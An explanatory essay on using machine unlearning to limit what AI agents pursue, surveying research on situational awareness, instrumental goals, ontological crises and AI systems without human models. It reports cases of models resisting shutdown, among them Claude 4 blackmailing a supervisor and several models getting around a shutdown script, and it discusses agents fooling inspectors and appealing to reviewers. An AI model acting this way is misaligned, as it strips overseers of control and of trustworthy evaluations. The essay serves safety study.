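# Making AI agents forget: removing knowledge to limit what they pursue

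## What does it mean to make an artificial agent forget its makers?

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. Researchers developed it to honour requests for the deletion of personal data, and some now consider it a way to make AI systems safer. One such proposal concerns artificial agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal, whether through a robot's body or through software alone. In its simplest form, a robot's operators tell it to forget everything about the people who built it and to keep all its other knowledge. The robot still knows how to weld and read a map, but no longer knows who designed it or who can switch it off.

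*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this proposal in the research literature. It discusses situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including who created it and how developers train and deploy such models. A model whose goals differed from its developers' could use this knowledge against them. It might play to the known biases of the people who grade its answers, or behave well during training so that nobody changes its objectives. Barez and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that unlearning could selectively remove a system's knowledge of its own situation, both to expose hidden misbehaviour and to prevent it.

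### An order, a deletion or a change to the network

The easiest way to carry out the proposal is to order the agent not to use or mention anything it knows about the people who built it. Many current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, and developers can put such an order in its system prompt, a passage that the software adds to every input. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes this as asking the model to pretend. It works best on well-known subjects such as Harry Potter, because the model needs a good knowledge of a subject to feign ignorance of it convincingly. The knowledge stays in the model, which can still draw on it in ways that nobody would think of as "using" it, such as guessing what a supervisor is likely to check.

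An order also has to say what the robot should forget. Liu's example is the address of an obscure person. To tell the model not to reveal it, the developer must put the address in the prompt, and the model may then leak it. Liu calls this a variant of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. An order to forget the makers has the same flaw, because naming them would identify them to a robot that had never heard of them, and even an order without names would reveal that there are makers and that somebody wants them forgotten. Filters that block unwanted outputs don't solve this problem. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a filter can recognise Spiderman only if it contains information about Spiderman, so the system as a whole keeps information that the model itself may lack.

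Deletion works well for anything the robot stores as a separate record. An older style of AI represents knowledge as logical sentences that a programmer can read. In 2017, Western Sydney University's *We all need to forget, even robots* gave the standard example, in which a program concludes from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety can fly. If a programmer deletes the sentence about Tweety, the conclusion no longer follows. A programmer could delete facts about the makers in the same way, but would also have to find anything the program had already worked out from them and saved elsewhere.

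Present-day agents also have records of this sort, such as logs, notes and databases of documents that they consult as they work. Liu considers moving all material that people might ask to have deleted into such an external store, so that honouring a request takes one database operation. This works only if someone first keeps the same material, including all its paraphrases and quotations, out of the network's training data. Some of what a model learns, such as a habit of writing concisely, also has no document behind it, so no one can remove it by deleting an entry.

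Knowledge inside the network is the hardest to remove. A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers in this calculation that training adjusts. Training has two stages. In pretraining, which comes first and takes much longer, the network predicts the next word in enormous quantities of general text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Post-training then adjusts the same weights to shape how the model behaves, for instance so that it follows instructions and gives its own name when a user asks. Training on a newspaper article about the makers therefore makes small shifts in a great many weights rather than creating a separate entry. Countless other texts shift those same weights. Bogen, Cooper and their co-authors, who include computer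 scientists and lawyers, conclude that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one piece of information in a trained model as one would in a database. Developers can instead delete the text from the training data and train a new model, at great expense.

"The robot has forgotten" can therefore mean either that the information was removed from the model or that it was suppressed, so that the model still contains it but doesn't reveal it. Instructions and filters only suppress information. Changing the weights may remove it or suppress it, and only testing can distinguish the two, because a model may answer "I don't know" in either case.

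Removal also does not guarantee that a model will never produce what developers took out. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse even though its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of the character.

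### Where unlearning came from

The wish to remove data from trained models grew out of privacy law. By October 2014, after the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the Union passed in 2016 and which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to erasure. A search engine can comply by removing a link from its index, but compliance is harder for a company that has trained a model on someone's data. Whether Article 17 applies to trained models is still disputed.

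The figure for Google comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, the 2015 paper by Cao and Yang that gave the field its name. They observed that computer systems derive further data from the data they hold, including backups, statistics, models, and the predictions of those models. They called this network of derived data the original data's lineage, and argued that a system has forgotten something only when the lineage is gone too. In one example, a colleague of theirs had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The colleague kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search from his history, because deleting the record had not removed its effect on the system's picture of him. Besides privacy, the paper gives two other motives for unlearning, which are security, when an attacker has slipped false examples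 into the training data, and usability, when wrong entries spoil recommendations.

Cao and Yang treated retraining from scratch as the naive method and looked for a faster one. An average illustrates their idea. Someone who has stored the sum of a million numbers and their count can forget one number by subtracting it from the sum and reducing the count by one, without revisiting the others. Many learning algorithms of the time depended on their data only through a small number of such sums. For one detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining to forget a single polluted sample took over a day, while the new method took less than a second. The training of a large neural network cannot be reduced to a few such sums, because each step starts from the weights produced by all the earlier steps.

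### The exact definition

Retraining is too slow to serve as the everyday method, but it became the standard of success. Let D be the training data. The forget set F holds the examples whose influence somebody wants to remove, and the retain set R holds all the others, on which the model should stay as it was. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can yield many different models. The definition therefore compares the full range of possible results and their probabilities. An unlearning procedure is exact if, for every choice of D and F,

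distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R).

Under this definition, no statistical test on the finished models could show whether developers had trained on everything and then unlearned F, or had never used F. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) credits the definition to Ginart and colleagues (2019), and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still uses essentially the same one.

A relaxed version of the definition allows a small difference between unlearning and retraining. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a member of the set may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small amount δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero gives back the exact definition. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a public competition, the only known way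 to unlearn exactly in the class of models that includes neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model. Methods that need less computation are approximate, and for large language models the approximation is usually unproven. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, add that unlearning differs from related techniques in being selective. Pruning also removes weights, but to make a network smaller rather than to remove particular knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can suppress a behaviour but often damages unrelated abilities.

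The definition concerns the influence of data, not ignorance of a subject. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), which argues that researchers have stretched the word "unlearning" too far, explains what follows from this. If a fact in the forget set also appears in the retain set, the retrained model will know it, and a correctly unlearned model should know it too. So if developers put the company's own web pages in the forget set but leave newspapers that name it in the retain set, exact unlearning would give them a robot that can still name its makers.

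Unlearning under this definition can also remove more than the operators want. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems. Unlearning those solutions must also remove any general mathematical skill that a model retrained without them would lack. A robot's makers likewise supply much of its training. If the forget set includes the examples they wrote for post-training, exact unlearning removes the conduct that those examples taught. The operators can then make the robot forget its makers and keep everything else of value only if nothing of value came from the forgotten material alone.

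### Why "everything about the makers" has no clean forget set

All of this assumes that somebody can write down the forget set. That is feasible for a customer's account data, but what to include for a person or an idea is mostly a matter of choice. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting the novelist Stephen King would mean forgetting just the facts of his life, or also his books, quotations from them, and discussion of the film adaptations. Liu asks whether forgetting Joe Biden includes forgetting the colour of his cat. Microsoft researchers who tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books warned that it might also lose general knowledge about the series, such as the information in Wikipedia entries.

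The set of data removed to make a model forget something can be too small or too large, as Bogen and colleagues show with Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted images that developers manage to find leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form would probably work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody meant to lose. They distinguish three things a request may target: observed information, which is the data the model received in training; latent information, which the model has picked up across many examples; and higher-order concepts such as "Spiderman". Only observed information can be listed item by item and removed before training.

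Information about a robot's makers falls under all three. A staff page with their names is observed information, as are their research papers, their comments in public code and their interviews, though finding every one of these among trillions of words is a large job. Their habits and preferences are latent in the examples they chose. "The people who built me" is a concept that a model could put together even without a staff page, from the general knowledge that robots come from companies and that companies employ engineers.

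The request is also ambiguous in a way that the one about Stephen King is not. It could mean that the robot should not know of certain engineers at all, or that it may know of them but not that they made it. The second reading involves far fewer facts. It is also closer to the worry about situational awareness, which is that a model will connect what it knows about developers to its own case. But this connection is hard to target with a forget set, because hardly any sentence in the training data states it outright and a model can infer it from many that do not.

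Yoon and colleagues conclude that such requests are policy decisions about what a model should and should not produce, and that they should have other names, such as suppression or editing. They accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term only where authors say which guarantee they claim. Most writing on AI safety still uses the word in the broad sense. The warning is useful nonetheless, because success in that sense has no fixed standard. Someone has to decide what a robot ignorant of its makers would be like before anyone can check whether a particular robot resembles it.

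### Knowledge, ability and propensity

The wide sense of "unlearning" spread as researchers' motives changed. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning by early December 2024, of which 428 had appeared that year, more than in all earlier years together. Only about 13 percent of the papers since 2016 mentioned the European regulation or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. By then developers were training language models on much of the internet, including material on weapons and hacking, and some researchers hoped to remove the dangerous parts from the models afterward. One widely used test from this period, the WMDP benchmark, consists of more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, which a model answers before and after unlearning.

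The thing to be forgotten also changed, and could now be knowledge, an ability or a propensity. Knowledge, in the narrow sense, is information such as a recipe or a name. An ability is something the model can do. Barez and colleagues stress that abilities arise from combinations of many pieces of knowledge, so a harmful ability can come from pieces that are harmless on their own. They therefore regard privacy, where the task is to remove identifiable items of data, as the most promising use of unlearning, and controlling abilities as much harder. A propensity is what the model tends to choose. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, from tendencies, such as dishonesty, and includes both among the things developers may want to remove from a model.

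A robot's knowledge of its makers is easy to distinguish from its abilities and propensities. The robot may know that a certain engineer approves its software updates. It also has the ability to write a persuasive message, which it needs for ordinary work and which its operators want to keep. Sending such messages to anyone who stands in the way of its task is a propensity. The proposal is to erase the knowledge in the hope of changing the propensity. Erasing the engineer's name leaves the robot with one fewer person to write to, but the robot may still tend to write to whoever it next finds in charge.

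## Can an agent want something it has no knowledge of?

The hope that erasing knowledge will change what a robot pursues rests on the argument that an agent chooses among outcomes it can represent, so it cannot aim at an outcome for which it has no concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the concepts that advanced AI systems may form, gives the example of a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. To have that goal, the machine needs a model of the world that includes paperclips. Similarly, a robot with no concept of its makers could not set out to please or deceive them.

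This is correct for goals, but knowledge also does other work in an agent. Suppose that an agent gives each possible outcome o a score U(o), its utility, and estimates the probability P(o | a) that an action a will lead to o. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Some knowledge, such as the concept of a paperclip, defines the goal and so appears in U. Other knowledge helps the agent work out how to achieve the goal, and appears in P and in the list of actions the agent considers. Electricity prices are not part of a paperclip machine's goal, but the machine needs to know them to work out that running at night is cheaper.

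A trained habit uses neither sort. If trainers reward a robot for slowing down near yellow vests, it may learn a direct link from yellow vests to slowing down, which will work whether or not the robot has any concept of a site inspector. Erasing everything it knows about inspectors would leave the habit in place.

The formula is an idealisation. Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model, and some philosophers doubt that artificial agents maximise anything. Finding out which of these roles a piece of knowledge plays in a trained network requires experiments, and experiments on how erasure alters a model's propensities have only recently begun. The formula is still useful because it shows that erasing knowledge can make an agent either safer or more dangerous.

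### Two robots

A delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers minus 5 for each person it hurts. If it stops whenever people are in its way, it delivers 9 parcels. If it pushes through, it delivers 10 but has a 0.4 chance of hurting one person. Stopping is worth 9 and pushing through is worth 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 8, so the robot stops.

Erasing the robot's concept of a person also erases the penalty for hurting one. Stopping still scores 9, but pushing through now scores 10, so the robot pushes through, even though the chance that it hurts somebody is still 0.4. It does this because it has lost its only reason to stop, not because it has acquired a wish to hurt people.

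Developers could cause the same accident without changing the robot's goal. Under that goal, pushing through is better than stopping whenever the robot estimates the chance of an injury at below 0.2. If developers keep the robot's concept of a person and the penalty, but erase what it knows about the harm a moving trolley does, its estimate may fall below 0.2, and it would then push through.

The second robot can earn 5 by honest work, or it can try to fool an inspector, which earns it 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. Cheating has an expected value of 7, so the robot cheats. If we erase its concept of an inspector, it cannot plan to fool one, and it goes back to honest work for 5. Erasure works here as its supporters hope, even though the robot's goal is still to earn as much as possible.

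This result depends on two further conditions. First, the robot must have no other way to describe the dishonest plan. If cheating means painting over cracked welds, and the robot has noticed that painted welds earn 10 about seven times in ten, it can keep painting without knowing that anyone inspects them. Second, the inspector must have been an opportunity and not a deterrent. If getting caught carries a fine of 10, cheating is worth only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the robot is honest because of the inspector. If it then forgets both the inspector and the fine but still knows how often painted welds earn 10, cheating looks worth 7 again.

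*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid-based test environments, includes a related problem called the absent supervisor. As *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes it, the agent knows whether anyone is supervising it, one path is shorter than the other, and safe behaviour means acting the same way whether or not a supervisor is there. An agent with no concept of supervision would act consistently, but it might take the shortcut every time.

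The two robots also differ in what they stand to gain by recovering the lost knowledge. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the usual measure of what information is worth to an agent, which is the expected value of its best decisions with the information minus that of its best decisions without it. This is 7 − 5 = 2 for the cheating robot, so if it can explore, it has a reason to look for whatever would raise its earnings. The concept of a person is worth 9 − 8 = 1 by the delivery robot's original goal, but after the erasure the robot scores its own conduct at 10 and has no reason to think anything is missing. An agent therefore has more reason to undo an erasure that removed a means to its goal than one that removed a safeguard.

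A test of a real model shows a similar distinction between means and motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts how researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Knowing about the affair gave the model a means of preventing the shutdown. If the researchers had left the affair out of the emails, the model would have had nothing to blackmail him with, but it would still have known about the shutdown.

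### Goals that do not depend on knowing the makers

Some goals arise as steps towards almost any other goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, without anyone programming it to do so. The robot can't win games while it is switched off. Philosophers call such steps instrumental goals, in contrast to final goals, which an agent values for their own sake. Bostrom generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in operation, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that doesn't value its own survival can therefore still have reason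 to survive, because doing so helps it achieve its final goals.

None of this requires the agent to know who made it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, supplies a framework in which the reason is easy to see. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. From any point t in the tree, the agent can still bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Write L(t) for this set, and u(t) for the highest expected utility that any lottery in it offers. Suppose that the agent, if it stays on, could still bring about everything that would happen if it were off, along with other things. Then L(off) is contained in L(on), and

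u(on) ≥ u(off)

for every possible utility function u. The maximum over a larger set cannot be lower. The inequality contains nothing about engineers, owners or anyone else.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) shows where knowledge of people does matter. The chess robot has a reason to avoid being unplugged even if it knows nothing about people. If it also believes that a particular roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and a utility function that covers only chess doesn't penalize murder. Removing the robot's knowledge of the roboticist therefore removes its reason to target that person. The robot can still guard the socket, harden its casing or store copies of itself elsewhere, and anyone who walks up to the socket would still be an obstacle.

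Simple learning systems need even less knowledge. In the off-switch environment of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent has to reach a goal square, but an interruption may stop it on the way. Stepping on a button disables the interruption but makes the path longer. The route over the button earns the most reward, and the grid contains no operator for the agent to know about. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) makes the same point about real machines. An agent that tries actions at random can happen to lock a door or disable its operator, and discover that its trials then last longer and bring more reward. It can learn this without being aware of a stop button. Hiding the button does not help much either, since the agent may infer its existence from other observations.

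Researchers disagree about how well instrumental goals predict the behaviour of real systems. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues proved that, in a standard mathematical model of decision-making, the best strategies for most goals keep options open and avoid shutdown, but they warned that trained systems rarely follow the best strategy. Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis but shows that in many situations no measure of power can rank an agent's options unless its final goals are already known. He argues that the prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

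Thorstad's objection is more relevant to forgetting. An agent may have several final goals, and staying on may serve one of them without serving them all together. Respect for human preferences, for example, could outweigh the reasons to resist shutdown. But an agent can only respect human preferences if it has a concept of humans, so developers who erase that concept bring the agent closer to the single-minded machine in Omohundro's argument.

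Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script in 88 to 95 percent of runs, though they had no reason to think that shutdown meant more than an interrupted task. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. All these models know a good deal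 about their makers, so the experiments did not test the effect of ignorance, but it was more information about the shutdown that made the models comply.

Bostrom argues that agents have an instrumental reason to prevent changes to their final goals, because a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. The delivery robot's future, judged by its original standard, is worth 9 with the concept of a person and 8 without it, so a robot that could compare the two would have a reason to resist an order to forget.

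### When a goal loses its terms

The parcel example assumed that when a concept is missing, the part of the utility function that depends on it is missing too, but other things could happen. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studied what happens to a goal when the agent replaces the concepts used to state it. In one of his examples, an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer has a clear meaning, and the agent cannot plan until somebody gives the goal a new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model of its environment.

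De Blanc's remedy is to translate the new model into the old one. For each state s of the new model, a function φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state r of the old model. The new utility of s is then an average of the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U_old(r), summed over all old states r.

He searches for φ and a translation in the opposite direction that together best let each model stand in for the other. A computer translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. The translation is good if the result matches the new model's prediction and if both models predict the same observations for the agent.

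De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and all other places got 0, as common sense would suggest. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models.

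Erasure differs from de Blanc's cases because the new model is poorer than the old one. Suppose the delivery robot used to distinguish people from boxes and now recognises only obstacles. His kind of translation would treat an obstacle as partly a person and partly a box. If w is the weight on "person", pushing through is worth 10 − 2w, since a person in the way carried an expected penalty of 0.4 × 5 = 2, and stopping is worth 9. The robot stops for both people and boxes if w is above one half, and pushes through both if w is below one half. No choice of w restores its former behaviour, because it can no longer tell the two apart. Somebody would also have to work out the translation while the old model still existed.

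The effect on an agent's goal depends on how much knowledge the developers erase. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes an ontic shift, in which an agent changes its mind about whether one particular thing exists, from an ontological shift, in which it stops believing in a whole class of things. Forgetting three named engineers is close to an ontic shift, and a goal about people in general would survive it. The essay's example of an ontological shift is an agent that developers have successfully made corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. If that agent later stops believing in human beings, it is unclear what its corrigibility would amount to.

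A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as the total of a reward signal, because the inputs stay the same whatever concepts the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this solution, since the signal only stands in for what the designers want and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Defining the goal this way would also make erasure less effective, because a robot that pursues high customer ratings only as a number would keep pursuing them after it had forgotten what a customer was.

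### An oracle with no concept of itself

Instead of leaving out knowledge of the agent's makers, or of people altogether, developers could leave out the agent's concept of itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2019 in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Byrnes imagined one that learns to predict missing pieces of data from the whole internet, much as the language model GPT-2 had learned to predict text. It would build a model of the world in which nothing is labeled "me". To find a cure for cancer, its operators would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment it describes.

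A system unaware of its own existence could read in the news about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico and predict what the project would do next. It would not conclude that it was that project, even if it was. Byrnes argued that a system cannot gain a first-person point of view from third-person information, however much it has, and that without self-awareness it could not plan to preserve itself or manipulate its users. In the terms used above, self-knowledge is knowledge about means, because to plan through its own outputs, a system must represent them in some way as things it can choose.

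Readers of the post doubted that the concept would stay out of the system. A system that affects the world will often predict it better if it takes its own influence into account, so training for accurate prediction may produce an unintended self-model. One commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether a given design would produce one, and Byrnes withdrew one of his three examples in response. Another reader suggested removing all traces of the system's influence from its input, but doubted that this would work. He had once worked for a company that removed identifying details from customers' data to the European legal standard, and the company later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to keep the program's information about its own workings separate from its model of the world, but said he did not know whether this was possible in a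 powerful system.

Other critics granted that the system would have no self-concept but denied that this made it safe. They pointed out that evolution has no awareness of anything, yet it has spread across the planet and become more efficient at producing new forms. Byrnes replied by ranking systems by how they come to do useful things. A rock does them no more often than chance, bacteria stumble on them and repeat them through selection, and humans do them from the start because they plan. He thought only planning through causes in the real world threatened catastrophe, and that requires a system to know that its computations have effects outside the computer. His critics replied that selection can also act on the oracles themselves. If operators shut down some projects and keep others, the survivors will tend to be those whose answers happen to encourage people to keep them running, even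 though no oracle planned this. This objection is hard to meet by changing what the system knows, because the selection happens outside it.

Another objection was commercial: agents are more useful than oracles, and anyone who owned a detailed model of the world could soon build an agent around it. Developers have done this with the large language models that followed GPT-2, training them to give their own names and carry out tasks. Byrnes himself did not think his idea would work for agents. He wrote in a footnote that a self-unaware agent would immediately start to model itself and adjust its behaviour to that model. A person learns about their own body by moving it and observing what happens, and a welding robot gets the same kind of evidence each time it moves its arm.

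## Would an AI without a model of people be safer?

A robot that has forgotten its makers may still know a great deal about people in general. The closest proposal that researchers have developed at length goes further, and would build an AI with little or no human model, which is an internal account of how people think, what they want and what they would approve of. Researchers debated this idea mainly between 2015 and 2021. The AI they had in mind was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason about as wide a range of subjects as a person can. It was not yet clear then that developers would try to build AGI by training it on human writing.

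### The behaviorist genie

*Behaviorist genie*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an advanced AI that understands material objects and technology extremely well but represents minds only through a short list of permitted models. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and a period when his colleagues thought it disreputable to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. A behaviorist genie might predict that somebody who touches a hot pan will pull away, without any account of what the person feels or believes.

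Yudkowsky hoped that this one restriction would prevent several dangers. An AI that cannot work out what its programmers believe would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. It also would not simulate people in such detail that the simulations are conscious and can suffer, a danger he calls mindcrime. Because the restriction covers artificial minds too, the AI would have more trouble redesigning itself to be smarter, and it would not try to predict the wishes of superintelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, which might otherwise gain some influence over it.

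The genie could still do important work with materials and machines, possibly enough to change humanity's prospects permanently. But Yudkowsky wrote that most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain, including how to make it accept correction. A genie told to build a bridge as cheaply as possible might still take the steel from neighbouring houses. The genie would also be little help in working out what people value or how other AI systems think, both of which its developers would badly want to know.

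He considered two ways to build one. In the first, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to a permitted model. In the second, the AI cannot improve itself, its programmers understand every algorithm in it, and human monitors must approve each new subject before the AI models it. The monitors could refuse to approve "how to manipulate programmers", but they would have to stay alert, and they could not keep up if the AI requested to model a new aspect of people every second.

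Both designs need a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a person, or something that people have affected. Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) explains why this is hard. Suppose an AI must predict everything in the world except the contents of your basement. Those contents are linked to your shopping, your electricity bill and the damp in your walls. To predict these well, the AI may build something that functions as a model of the basement without being labelled as one. Similarly, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime would have to avoid adding up its digits, because they add up to 9 and any number whose digits add up to 9 is divisible by 9. She would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1).

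People are harder to exclude from an AI's model than a basement is, because they have affected far more of the world. Yudkowsky allowed that a practical exclusion could be imperfect, since the AI doesn't need to be both perfectly ignorant of minds and perfectly accurate about everything else. But the exclusion might not last. According to *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a post on the same kind of restriction, an AI may find that it has to lift the restriction to do its job. Its developers would then have no say in how it handled the forbidden subject.

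Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made two objections in a comment on the Arbital article. He thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He wrote that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause harm in some other way.

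### Why a human test means less to a system that knows the testers

The fullest case for doing without human models is *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their main argument depends on the difference between what people want on reflection and the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it. A human model describes the procedures. An AI that predicts very accurately whether people will approve a plan has learned what they approve of, which sometimes includes bad plans.

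Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI that designs the public transport for a new city. Its developers are not sure it is safe, so they run it in isolation on data for an invented city, then for a much stranger one. Each time it produces sensible-looking designs, with arguments and measurements to support them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the developers should trust these designs more if the system has no model of humans. Such a system models transport but not its reviewers, so if its design looks good, that is most likely because it is good. A system that does model humans may instead have found a design that appeals to the reviewers, and they cannot easily discover this because the test relies on their own judgement.

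Bayes' rule shows the size of the effect. The chance that a design is good, given that it looks good, is

P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) · P(good) / P(looks good).

Suppose half the designs a system proposes are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If bad designs win approval only by accident, say 10 percent of the time, an approved design has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90 percent chance of being good. If the system has learned what impresses reviewers, and 80 percent of its bad designs win approval, that chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent. Approval then barely raises the chance above the original 50 percent, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

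Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. An audit becomes less independent as the mutual information between a system's outputs and the reviewers' judgement increases, meaning that each reveals more about the other. They compare this to an exam, where a student's score shows fairly well what they know if they studied the subject, but shows mainly an ability to pass if they studied past papers.

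Removing the human model does not fully solve the problem. If developers reject a flawed design, repair the system and try again, they will eventually keep a version that passes, perhaps because they cannot see its flaws. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure toward hidden flaws is weaker than in a system that predicts approval, because it acts only when the developers reject a version and change it. A system that predicts approval can search for pleasing designs every time it works on a problem.

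Later research on language models supports their diagnosis. Developers commonly train these models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that when raters see only part of what a system does, this method can reward the system for making its work look better than it is. It also cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. But all large language models learn from human writing, so these experiments cannot show how much better a system ignorant of people would have done.

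The transport example also favours the argument. One reader of the post pointed out that travel time and reliability are standards of good transport that do not depend on anyone's opinion. A system with no model of people can aim at those. A task such as improving the lives of the elderly has no similar standards.

### Bugs, threats and simulated people

Even developers with a correct theory of safe AI might make a mistake in the code. An AI's behaviour depends on what it knows, and a bug changes that dependence in unintended ways. Kumar and Garrabrant would therefore prefer the system's knowledge to have little to do with human preferences. Their simplest example is a bug that flips the sign of the system's utility function, turning U into −U. A system meant to maximise the number of puzzles it solves would then avoid solving puzzles, while one meant to satisfy human preferences would look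 for whatever people want least.

OpenAI researchers made this mistake in the same year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model on human ratings. The text stayed fluent, instead of turning into gibberish as it normally would, because the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that, which the researchers described as "maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

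Readers of *Thoughts on Human Models* disagreed about how strongly such cases favour keeping an AI ignorant of people. A system built only to make paperclips might kill everyone, but its goal doesn't involve making people suffer, whereas a system with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might do terrible things to human brains. One reader countered that the paperclip system would have no scruples about threatening people with suffering to get its way, while the system with flawed values might keep enough compassion to hold back. The delivery robot had the same problem as the paperclip system, because it lost its reason to stop when it lost its concept of a person.

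Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation. A good psychological model of people helps a system predict which mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. The system could use these predictions to hide its activities or get into supposedly secure systems. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. A reader replied that a police department could train a simple statistical program to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and nobody would fear that it was close to committing the perfect crime. The reply works for a program that makes one kind of prediction and has no goals, but less well for a general system that plans.

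If an AI accurately represents what people value and cares about it, an outsider could also extort the AI by threatening to destroy those things. A system that cares only about puzzles is vulnerable only to threats against puzzles. Kumar and Garrabrant list this among the risks from bugs because inadequate security would make it worse, but another reader objected that anyone with goals can be threatened, however well their software works.

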